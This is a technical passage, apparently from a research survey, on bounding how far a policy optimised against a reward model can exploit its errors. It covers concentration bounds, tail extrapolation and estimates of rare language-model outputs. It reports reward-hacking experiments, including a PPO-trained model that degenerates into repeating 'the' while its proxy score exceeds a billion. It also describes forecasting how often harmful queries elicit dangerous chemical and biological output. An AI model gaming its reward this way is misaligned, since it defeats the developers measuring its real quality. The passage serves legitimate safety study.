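The Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting formulas above hold for a single λ chosen before labelling. But the best λ depends on the unknown function Λ, so a developer will want to calculate the limit on exploitation at many values of λ and report the lowest. This selects values of λ at which the confidence bound happened to come out low. If the bound fails 5% of the time at each of 20 values, the chance that it fails at any of them could be much higher than 5%. Duffy and Williamson note that earlier work on estimating Λ derived concentration inequalities for one λ at a time, although many applications depend on the whole function.

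The developer could use some of the labels to choose λ and the rest to calculate the bound. Alternatively, they could list 20 values of λ in advance and allow each a failure probability of 0.25%, so that the total is at most 5%. The list does not need to cover every λ, because any λ gives a valid limit and a slightly suboptimal one loosens it only a little. Using the smaller failure probability also has little effect, because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm, divided by N. It doubles the betting bound's multiplier of exp(λB) from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

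Maurer and Pontil also prove a version of their inequality for infinite families of functions, which would cover all λ at once. Its constants are too large to be useful here. At N = 10,000, its last term is at least 0.02 × exp(λB), which is worse than Hoeffding's bound.

Bands need no correction for multiple values of λ, since a band covers all λ at once. Hoeffding's limit is never lower than the limit from the one-sided band, so it also holds for every λ at once.

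The table shows these methods applied to the running example, given that no error exceeds 10. A standard normal error above 10 is so rare that imposing this maximum changes nothing else. The betting and Bernstein columns use the correction for 20 values of λ, from 0.05 to 1. The figures use the true MGF instead of M̂, but the two differ by only a percent or two at these values.

| KL budget K | True limit | Limit if 3/N of responses have an error of B | Betting | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding or equal-width band |
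|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At eight nats the three methods only repeat the assumption that no error exceeds 10.

The third column shows why better statistical methods cannot improve these limits much. If a method reported a limit below the third column for every sample without an error of 10, it would fail for a proxy that makes such an error in slightly less than 3/N of responses. More than 5% of samples from that proxy would contain no such error, and the method's limit would be too low for all of them. A valid method can therefore report a limit below the third column for some samples without such an error only if it reports a higher limit for others.

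More labels help slowly. With a million labels, the third column's entry at eight nats falls from 9.9 to 7.0, still above the true limit of 4.0.

### Where a maximum could come from

In telecommunications, each traffic source has a declared peak rate, which can serve as B. The *effective bandwidth* of a source is Λ(θ)/θ for the traffic it sends, so estimating it is the same problem as estimating the entropic risk of the proxy error. Györfi, Rácz and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution-free confidence intervals for measurement of effective bandwidth*, combine Hoeffding's inequality with the declared peak rates. Despite the title, the intervals are not distribution-free in the strict sense of the previous section, since they depend on those rates.

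The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to clip its score at some ceiling c and use the clipped score both in training and in calculating the errors. The error is then at most c − g, where g is the lowest possible ground truth. This bound depends on g as well as c, so if an answer can have a true value of −1,000, a proxy clipped at 10 can still overrate it by 1,010. Clipping the proxy from below does not limit overrating.

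Clipping the proxy doesn't give a useful guarantee when the budget is large. Suppose the ground truth ranges from 0 to 10 and the developer clips the proxy at 10, so that B is 10. At two nats the betting limit is 3.8, so a policy with an average proxy score of 7 has an average ground truth of at least 3.2. At eight nats the limit is 10, so the guaranteed minimum is −3, which is uninformative because the ground truth can't be negative. The same problem arises with any ceiling c. If g is the lowest possible ground truth, then once the limit on the mean error reaches c − g, the guaranteed ground truth is the average proxy score minus c − g, which can't exceed g because the average proxy score can't exceed c.

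A lower ceiling helps at small budgets. If the developer clips at 8 instead and the error distribution otherwise stays the same, the two-nat betting limit falls from 3.8 to 3.1. But training can then no longer distinguish between answers that score above 8.

A provable maximum can also be too large to be useful. Budde and colleagues consider a system that collects rewards until it reaches a goal. If the number of steps is limited, the total reward is at most the largest reward per step times the maximum number of steps. If it is unlimited, they can still prove that runs beyond a certain length contribute less than a chosen amount to the average, so the total reward of the remaining runs has a finite range. But for a system with only five states, that length exceeds 100 million steps. For such cases they recommend reporting a lower confidence limit instead of an upper one.

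They also tested what happens when an analyst ignores the problem. In their example, a large reward occurs about once in 1,000 runs, and the analyst calculates an ordinary 95% interval for the mean from 500 runs. The interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time. About 61% of such samples contain no large reward, so nearly all the failures came from samples that looked normal.

### Sub-Gaussian error with a known σ

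By Hoeffding's lemma, an error between A and B is sub-Gaussian with σ = (B − A)/2. This σ is usually too large to help. For example, if errors lie between −10 and 10, σ is 10 and the limit for one nat is the mean error plus 14, even though no error exceeds 10. The sub-Gaussian assumption is useful only if the developer has reason to believe σ is much smaller.

If they do, estimation becomes easy. The log MGF is at most λμ + λ²σ²/2, where μ is the mean error under the reference, so μ is the only unknown. The average of N independent errors is sub-Gaussian with constant σ/√N, and therefore

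E_Q[X] ≤ X̄ + σ√(2 ln(1/α)/N) + σ√(2K)

with confidence 1 − α, where X̄ is the average error in the sample. This covers all budgets and all λ at once because it estimates a single number. With σ = 1, 10,000 labels and K = 8, the limit is typically 4.02, compared with a true value of 4. A hundred labels would already give about 4.24.

The exp(K) law from the third section no longer applies, because all the information about the tail comes from the assumption. If σ is actually 2, the true limit can be as high as 8, and more labels will only make the estimate of the mean more precise.

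Could the developer estimate σ from the labels? By definition, σ² is at least 2(Λ(λ) − λμ)/λ² for every λ, so a natural estimate of σ² is the largest value of this expression with the sample versions of Λ and μ. As λ approaches zero the expression approaches the variance, so σ is never less than the standard deviation. It can be very much more. Take standard normal error, except that one response in 100,000 has an error of 100. The standard deviation is 1.05. But near λ = 0.23 the rare error dominates the MGF, and σ² is about

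100²/(2 × ln(100,000)) = 434,

which makes σ about 21. Nine samples in ten miss the rare error and give an estimate close to 1.

The estimate can also be finite when no σ exists, as with Laplace error. For Laplace error with variance 1, 10,000 labels would typically give an estimated σ of about 1.5. That estimate implies limits on exploitation of 6 at eight nats and 9 at eighteen, but the true limits are 7.6 and 15.1.

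The labels can show that a proposed σ is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the running example, Λ̂(6) averages 14.6. By the previous section's lower bound, Λ(6) is then at least about 11.6, which rules out any σ below about 0.8.

### A known limit on the mean of exp(2λX)

The weakest of the four assumptions is that, for one particular λ, the mean of exp(2λX) is at most a known number S. This limits the second moment of exp(λX), which is enough to give its mean a confidence bound even though exp(λX) may have no maximum. For an upper limit, the ordinary average suffices:

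M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + √(2S × ln(1/α)/N).

The proof applies the inequality exp(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2, which holds for y ≥ 0, to a small multiple of exp(λX). This bounds the probability that the average of the non-negative variable exp(λX) falls far below its mean.

In the running example, take λ = 2 and suppose the developer knows that the mean of exp(4X) is at most its true value, exp(8) ≈ 2,981. The square root is then 1.3, while the true MGF is 7.4. At K = 2 the limit on the mean error is 2.08, close to the true value of 2. If S were ten times too large, the limit would be only 2.23, because the logarithm reduces the effect.

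But the assumption is a limit on an MGF, so the developer can use it directly in the change-of-measure bound, without any labels. Setting λ = 4 gives a limit of (K + 8)/4, which is 2.5 at two nats. The labels lower this to 2.08. At eight nats the assumption alone gives 4.0, the exact answer, while the limit from the labels at λ = 2 is 5.1. For larger budgets the labels are redundant, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the developer's reason for believing in S.

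The ordinary average has one practical weakness, which is that a single large error can make the limit uselessly high. One error of 10 among 10,000 labels adds about 49,000 to M̂(2). Catoni (2009), in *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables*, replaces the average by one in which extreme values count for less. Starting from a guess of zero, the estimate is

(1/(Na)) × [T(aY₁) + ... + T(aY_N)], where T(x) = ½ ln((1 + x + x²/2)/(1 − x + x²/2)).

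Here Yᵢ is exp(λXᵢ), and a is √(2 ln(1/α)/(NS)). For small x, T(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary labels count almost in full. T(x) never exceeds 0.88, and it falls back towards zero for very large x. In this example no label can change the estimate by more than 0.2. Adding the same square root as before to the estimate gives an upper limit, and subtracting it gives a lower limit with the same confidence. The ordinary average has no comparable two-sided guarantee. Catoni shows that, for the worst distribution with a given variance, the average's margin of error grows roughly like 1/√α as the allowed failure probability α shrinks, while his estimator's grows only like √ln(1/α).

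This robustness is a drawback when auditing a proxy. The estimator almost ignores an error of 10 because such errors can't matter much if S is correct, but a developer who finds one should doubt S. That error alone raises the sample average of exp(4X) to about 2 × 10^13. If S is correct, twenty times the true mean is at most 60,000, and by Markov's inequality the sample average exceeds that threshold no more than 5% of the time.

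Catoni also considers a developer who can bound the kurtosis (the fourth moment about the mean divided by the square of the variance) but not the second moment. The developer can then estimate the variance along with the mean and still get a valid confidence interval. For an MGF, this replaces one tail assumption with another further into the tail, since the fourth moment of exp(λX) is the MGF at 4λ. The method also needs many labels. With 10,000 labels, it can handle a kurtosis of up to roughly 1,000. If the error is standard normal, the kurtosis of exp(λX) exceeds that once λ passes about 1.3, which corresponds to a budget of less than one nat. Without a bound on either the variance or the kurtosis, the estimator can still adapt to the unknown variance, but Catoni notes that the developer can no longer calculate a confidence interval from the data.

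## Can the unseen tail be extrapolated from the errors that were seen?

Every upper limit in the previous section depends on a constant that the developer has to know before labelling. The developer can instead estimate the tail with *extreme value theory*. Engineers use it to design defences against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood when their records cover only a century. They fit a curve to the largest floods on record and extend it. A developer could likewise fit a curve to the 200 largest errors among 10,000 labelled responses and use it to estimate how often much larger errors occur.

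### The tail above a threshold

Choose a threshold u, keep only the errors that exceed it, and subtract u from each. The results are the *excesses*. For nearly every distribution in common use, the excesses come closer and closer to a single family of distributions as u rises. This is the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the 1970s. The family is the *generalised Pareto distribution*, for which

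Pr[excess > y] = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls as y grows. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/s), an exponential distribution. The developer only has to estimate s and ξ, and the sign of ξ largely determines whether the change-of-measure bound is finite.

| Shape ξ | Tail | MGF |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Power law: the probability falls like y^(−1/ξ) | Infinite for every λ above 0 |
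| Zero | Exponential | Finite only for λ below 1/s |
| Negative | Stops at s/\|ξ\| above the threshold | Finite for every λ |

The middle row applies when the tail is exactly exponential. Many other distributions only approach a shape of zero as the threshold rises, including normal error, which is light-tailed, and log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed but still has a lighter tail than any power law. So even a developer who knew that the limiting shape was exactly zero would not know whether a finite guarantee existed.

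In practice the developer has to estimate ξ, and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 200 exceedances and a true shape of zero, the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. The limit on exploitation is infinite for any budget at the upper end of that interval, while at the lower end no error can be more than about 7s above the threshold. Collecting more labels narrows the interval, to about −0.014 to 0.014 with 20,000 exceedances, without resolving the question. If the true shape is zero, the interval includes some positive values in 97.5% of samples, however many labels there are.

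### Extrapolating in the running example

The threshold must be high enough for the excesses to follow a generalised Pareto distribution, but low enough to leave sufficient data for the fit. For the 200 largest of 10,000 standard normal errors, the threshold is about 2.05 and the mean excess is 0.37. The generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as these excesses has a shape of −0.11. The limiting shape is zero, but normal tails approach it very slowly. An estimate of −0.11 from 200 excesses has a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.01.

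The table shows the limits on exploitation for different shapes in this interval. Every row has the same mean excess, 0.37, and uses the normal distribution below the threshold.

| Shape | Largest possible error | Limit at 8 nats | Limit at 18 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.23 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| −0.11 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 0 | None | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Any positive value | None | Infinite | Infinite |
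| True values for normal error | None | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Extrapolation improves the estimate. At 18 nats the plug-in estimator gives about 3.9, and the fitted curve gives 5.2, much closer to the true 6. The fitted value is too low because the fitted tail ends at 5.9, while the normal tail is unbounded. The result provides no guarantee, because the interval for the shape parameter just reaches positive values, for which the limit is infinite. A developer could exclude positive values, but that would mean assuming a light tail, much as in the previous section.

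Sadana and colleagues note that generalised Pareto fits, which analysts commonly use for other measures of tail risk such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, do not carry over directly to the entropic risk. The table suggests this is because the average of the worst 1% of errors hardly changes between a shape of −0.01 and one of 0.01, while the entropic risk changes from finite to infinite. Their bias correction, described in the second section, avoids this by fitting normal mixtures, which always have a finite MGF.

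### The Hill estimator

The *Hill estimator* is a simpler tool for when the analyst already believes the tail follows a power law. It is the average of ln(X/u) over the k largest errors X, where u is the next largest error. If the tail is exactly a power law, this average estimates ξ with a standard error of ξ/√k.

The result can mislead for any other tail, because the estimate is always positive. In the running example it is about 0.16 with k = 200, and the standard error of 0.01 makes that look like clear proof of a heavy tail, although the error is normal. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k. The plot should level off for a power law, but for normal error the estimate keeps falling as k shrinks and the threshold rises, reaching about 0.09 at k = 20.

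The estimate also depends on where zero is on the scale, because it uses ratios of errors. Adding 10 to every error would reduce the estimate from 0.16 to about 0.03 without changing the tail's shape. This matters for reward models, whose scores often have an arbitrary zero point.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues applied these tools to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. Besides Hill plots, Kwa and colleagues used Q-Q plots, which plot the sorted scores against the values expected from a chosen distribution. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits.

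Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked approximately normal. In the Starling case, the Hill plot never levelled off and the Q-Q plot against an exponential distribution bent downwards, a sign of a tail lighter than exponential. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the exponential plot had one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high thresholds but fluctuated at lower ones. An estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because normal error can produce 0.16. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the results for Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

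All of these measurements describe the reward, not the proxy error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests light-tailed error. They acknowledge that the reward can be light-tailed while the error and the ground truth are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual, since extreme errors would have to be cancelled by extreme ground-truth values. For example, a response with a ground truth of −1,000 and a proxy score of 3 has an error of 1,003, but its proxy score is ordinary. Rare, disastrous answers that the reward model scores as ordinary would fit this pattern, and they are among the cases that a developer would most want to detect.

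Sampling also says little about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score and that was developed for attacking language models. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence of

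0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but those inputs give 0.019. Adding the two scores gives 0.02571, so Llama's average score may have been −0.3329, with the minus sign lost in the formula. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, which would be enough for a policy to always return a response from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own. Kwa and colleagues conclude that this search found nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that a heavy tail would allow, though they can't rule them out among more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

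To test what training does when the tail is heavy, they also took one reward model's score as the ground truth and added an artificial error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B on the sum with PPO, adjusting the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" a little too often. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy score passed one billion. In simpler simulations of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, the ground truth rose steadily when the error was normal. With log-normal or other heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first, then began to decline when n was between 100 and 1,000. These experiments confirm that the shape of the tail matters, but they are not evidence about the errors of real reward models, because the heavy tails were artificial.

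### Worst cases under a shape constraint

A developer could consider every curve with a plausible shape and take the worst, rather than fitting just one. Lam and Mottet (2017), whose method Sadana and colleagues summarise, calculate worst-case bounds on tail risk by assuming that the density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls more and more slowly. Normal, exponential and power-law densities are all convex far enough into the tail.

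Convexity alone gives no finite limit on the MGF, however. In the running example, suppose the developer knows the density's height and slope at 2.05 and knows that 2% of responses have errors above 2.05. A convex density can't fall below its tangent line at 2.05, so at least 1.2% of responses must have errors between 2.05 and 2.54. The remaining 0.8% can spread over an arbitrarily wide range of errors.

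A real sample would rule out that extreme case, since about 80 of the 10,000 errors would be enormous, but it would not rule out a smaller version. If one response in a million has an error drawn from a density that falls linearly to zero at 1,000, the tail as a whole is still convex and 99% of samples look unchanged, but Λ(1) rises from 0.5 to about 973. The contamination argument from the fourth section therefore works under this constraint too.

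A stronger constraint, that the *hazard rate* never decreases beyond the threshold, does produce a finite limit. The hazard rate at x is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. Under this constraint, the tail must fall at least as fast as an exponential whose rate is the hazard rate at the threshold. For standard normal error and a threshold of 2.05, that rate is 2.42. The worst case is then 5.1 at eight nats and 9.5 at eighteen, before any allowance for sampling error, while the true values are 4 and 6. But the constraint rules out log-normal and power-law tails, as well as any rare cluster of large errors beyond the ordinary ones, and the labels can't confirm that either is absent.

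### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The case for extrapolation is stronger if it has worked on language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested whether a developer can use a few hundred queries to forecast the worst response among tens of thousands. Most queries that ask for dangerous information fail, but each has some probability p of producing the harmful output, which the paper calls the query's *elicitation probability*. For a specific output, Jones and colleagues could calculate p from the model's token probabilities, even when it was far too small to observe by sampling.

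Their forecasting method has three steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and can take any value.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each one.
3. Extend the line to the fraction that corresponds to a larger deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

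A straight line in step 2 means an exponential tail, so the method assumes a shape parameter of zero and estimates only the scale. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with scaling laws. A language model's loss falls predictably as training continues, and taking the maximum over more queries is also a form of optimisation. They add that maxima from many different distributions converge to the shape-zero case.

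They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological topics and tested four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The baseline failed because its fit depended mostly on the middle of the data, as it did for the maximum-likelihood mixtures in the second section.

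Although 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the rest must have missed by far more. Some of this error is noise from using only ten scores. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would exceed a given elicitation probability, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error. In a smaller test where any output containing a key term counted, which required repeated sampling, the average miss was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

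A developer would need to extrapolate proxy error much further at eighteen nats than at eight. At eight nats, the worst policy in the running example makes errors centred on 4, which the reference exceeds about once in 32,000 responses. This is only three times rarer than one in 10,000, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. At eighteen nats, the errors centre on 6, and errors that large are 100,000 times rarer than one in 10,000 under the reference. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested covered only a factor of 900.

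### Estimating small probabilities directly

Another approach uses the model itself as well as its outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the probability that a random input makes a small transformer predict a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running the models on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the token.

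Two of the estimators used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely and then reweighting the results. Two others used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal states or output scores without finding an input that produces the token. The better of these two splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. The 65,536 recorded states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token.

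Both importance-sampling methods did better than the recombination method in models with one, two and four layers. The simplest extrapolation, which treated the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as normally distributed, hardly improved on guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation because searching for inputs is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, we can't feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but we can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

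In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this ranking depends on how the comparison treats errors. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all in the deepest tail, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Overestimating is safer than underestimating for a guarantee, and this method came out ahead when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

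Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased overall, but it samples from a distribution fitted to the internal states, so its estimates depend on the tail of that fit. Fitting normal distributions gave a median tuning loss five times higher than fitting heavier-tailed Student-t distributions. Even with Student-t distributions, some estimates were far too low, and Parulekar and Liu traced these to a mismatch between the fitted tail and the real one.

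Their method is a form of multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the most extreme cases and generates new ones near them. If every stage keeps a tenth, the cases that survive five stages represent about one in 100,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to prompts and need no access to a model's internals. They estimated how often ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts they used, and they caution against reading them as rates in actual use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead fixes the prompt, samples from a version of the model steered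 towards harmful answers, and then reweights the results.

All of these methods need a rule that a computer can apply to any output, such as whether it contains a certain token or exceeds a certain length. Proxy error has no such rule, because calculating it requires the ground truth. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge complicated properties, such as whether a program contains bugs. A developer who did this for proxy error would measure the disagreement between two proxies, and would miss any response that both overrate.

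### Errors with a separate cause

The main objection to extrapolation is that the largest errors may have different causes from the moderate ones. Moderate errors might come from the reward model's slight preference for long answers, and an error of 1,000 from a bug in how it handles an unusual character. The developer can't learn about the bug by studying the preference for long answers. In the contaminated example from the fourth section, where one response in 100,000 has an error of 1,000, nine samples in ten contain only normal errors. In those samples, the fitted shape is about −0.11, as before, and the fitted curve puts the largest possible error at 5.9.

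This does not contradict the theorem behind the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the tail as the threshold rises. In the contaminated example, the errors of size 1,000 outnumber the normal ones only beyond a threshold of about 4.26. The largest of 10,000 normal errors averages 3.85, so the part of the tail that matters begins just beyond the data. A developer would need 20 million labels to see 200 of the large errors. Multilevel splitting can fail for a related reason. It works from moderate errors towards larger ones, and a bug with no milder version produces no moderate errors to start from.

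The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are evidence that some language-model tails are smooth over two or three orders of magnitude. If separate causes commonly took over in the tail, most forecasts from a few hundred queries should have been too low, but only a third were. This evidence applies less well to proxy error, for two reasons. First, all the queries on a given topic came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were unusually alike. Second, Jones and colleagues had a continuous measure of risk for every query, which registered a harmful output long before it appeared. A label gives only the error of the response sampled from the reference, so a bug that was never sampled adds nothing to the data.

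Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and they warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Optimising against a proxy also deliberately changes the distribution, but the change-of-measure bound accounts for this if the developer has the correct tail under the reference distribution.

A developer can run a similar test on their own labels by fitting the tail to 1,000 of them and forecasting the largest errors among the other 9,000. If the forecast is badly wrong, the developer has good reason to distrust the curve. A successful forecast supports extrapolation by about one order of magnitude, which may be enough for a budget of eight nats if all the errors have similar causes. But a one-in-100,000 bug has a 91% chance of not appearing in the 9,000 held-out labels, and the forecast would then succeed despite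 the bug.

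## Where should the ground-truth labels be collected?

So far, every labelled response has come from the reference policy. A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could instead label responses from a policy that makes errors more often, which would show more of the tail, or from the optimised policy itself, once it exists. Even when sampling from the reference policy, the developer has to decide how many prompts to use and how many responses to label for each.

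### Prompts and responses

A labelled sample has two levels, because the developer first draws prompts and then draws responses to them. The Λ of the earlier sections is the *pooled* log MGF, which treats all responses to all prompts as one population. Each prompt i also has its own log MGF, Λᵢ(λ), calculated from the reference's responses to that prompt alone. Applying the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to each prompt and averaging the results gives

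E_Q[X] ≤ (K + the average of Λᵢ(λ) over prompts)/λ,

where K limits the KL divergence averaged over prompts. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, proves the matching identity for rewards: the highest achievable mean reward minus β times the average KL divergence is β times the average of the per-prompt log normalisers. Replacing the reward with the error and β with 1/λ gives the bound above.

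The average of the per-prompt log MGFs is never more than the pooled log MGF, by Jensen's inequality, so the pooled bound is valid but looser. It allows for the policy changing which prompts arrive, which no policy can do. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads the reward model to overrate every response by 10 points, and all other prompts produce no error. The mean error is then 0.01 for every policy. The per-prompt bound approaches 0.01 as λ grows, while the pooled bound at one nat is 2.2.

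In the running example, suppose half of the error's variance comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between responses to the same prompt. The average per-prompt log MGF is then λ²/4 instead of λ²/2, and the bound falls from √(2K) to √K. At K = 8 nats, the bound is 2.8 instead of 4.

The tighter bound is harder to estimate because the developer has to take a separate logarithm for each prompt, using only that prompt's responses. Each logarithm is too low on average, for the reason given in the second section, and averaging over more prompts does not remove the bias. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 labels at K = 2, where the best λ is 2.83 and the average per-prompt log MGF is 2.

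| Prompts × responses per prompt | Average estimate (true value 2) | Standard error from the choice of prompts | Resulting limit (true value 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1.47 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| 100 × 100 | 1.88 | 0.2 | 1.37 |

With one response per prompt, the estimate is λ times the average error, so a developer who minimised over λ would report a limit close to the average error. Collecting one response per prompt suits the pooled log MGF much better, because the 10,000 errors it produces are independent, as the confidence bounds in the fifth section require.

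Correcting the bias with a formula helps only a little. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) proves that the logarithm of an average of m bounded positive values is too low by about s²/(2mμ²), where μ and s² are their mean and variance. It also proves that adding the sample version of this term removes most of the bias when m is large. But for positive values this correction can never exceed one half, however heavy the tail. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* also proves an upper limit on the bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With its default settings, the exponentials range from 1 to 148, and the largest variance this range allows gives a limit of 113 for 24 responses, even though the logarithm itself can't exceed 5.

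Developers already estimate per-prompt log MGFs from very few responses, but for the reward rather than the error. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew eight reference responses to each maths problem, scored them 1 or 0, and used the resulting estimates as training targets. When they tried between 1 and 32 responses per problem, test accuracy began to level off at eight. Estimation was easy because they used the equivalent of λ = 2, so the exponentials varied only by a factor of 7.4, while the training itself used the equivalent of λ = 1,000. They also prove that at very large λ the estimate becomes the best score among the eight responses, which is another case of linearization.

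The guarantee assumes that the reference solves every problem with at least some minimum probability. This is reasonable for correct answers, because training is unlikely to teach a model to solve problems that it never solves beforehand. The equivalent assumption for proxy error would be that large errors have at least some known probability on every prompt where they occur, and a developer has no basis for assuming that.

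A compromise is to group the prompts, for example into ten topics with 1,000 labels each, and average the topics' log MGFs, weighting each topic by its share of the prompts. The result lies between the per-prompt average and the pooled value, so the bound remains valid, and each log MGF is estimated from 1,000 labels instead of the ten for a single prompt.

### Sampling from tilted policies

Labels go further on tilted policies, where the errors that dominate the MGF are common. Since Λ(0) is 0 and the slope of Λ at t is the mean error under the reference tilted by exp(tX),

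Λ(λ) = the integral, from t = 0 to t = λ, of the mean error under the distribution tilted by exp(tX).

Physicists call this *thermodynamic integration*. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) derives it and notes that drawing t at random between the two ends gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithm. The downward bias disappears because the method never takes the logarithm of an average. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) uses the same formula to calculate guarantees about how neural networks perform on new data.

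In the running example, the mean error under the tilt at t is t, so the integral is λ²/2, the correct value. To estimate Λ(6), the developer could space 100 values of t evenly between 0 and 6, label one response from each tilted distribution, and multiply the average error by 6. The standard error would be 0.6, and an error of that size would change the limit on exploitation at 18 nats by only 0.1. The plug-in estimate of Λ(6) from 10,000 labels on the reference is too low by 3.4.

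If the developer can sample only from some other policy S, importance weighting corrects for the difference:

MGF = the mean, under S, of exp(λX) × P(response)/S(response).

The exp(K) law then applies to the divergence of the tilted distribution from S instead of from the reference. If errors under S are normal and centred on 5, and those under the tilted distribution are centred on 6, that divergence is half a nat. But a badly chosen S can be worse than the reference. The standard tilt for estimating a rare event's probability shifts the distribution towards the event's most likely form. Li and colleagues show that even with this tilt, the relative error grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. Their improvements need gradients of the function that defines the event, which a human grader doesn't supply.

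Another approach moves from the reference to the tilted distribution in small steps. In *Annealed Importance Sampling*, Neal passes each sample through a sequence of intermediate distributions, adjusting it at each one and multiplying the weights from all the steps. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of the MGF. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) explains that Neal's method averages the weights, whereas thermodynamic integration averages their logarithms. Taking the logarithm of Neal's estimate brings back the downward bias, though the bias is smaller if the steps are small.

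Small steps can still fail if the distribution changes abruptly between them. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, prove a limit on the work that annealed importance sampling needs, and this limit grows with how far probability has to move along the path. They show that the usual kind of path, such as tilting by exp(tX), can require very large movements when the target has separate clusters. The contaminated example from the fourth section has this problem. Errors of 1,000 make up 0.001% of responses under the reference, 18% at t = 0.01 and 82% at t = 0.013. A perfect sampler would find them immediately, but one that makes small edits to ordinary responses might never reach them.

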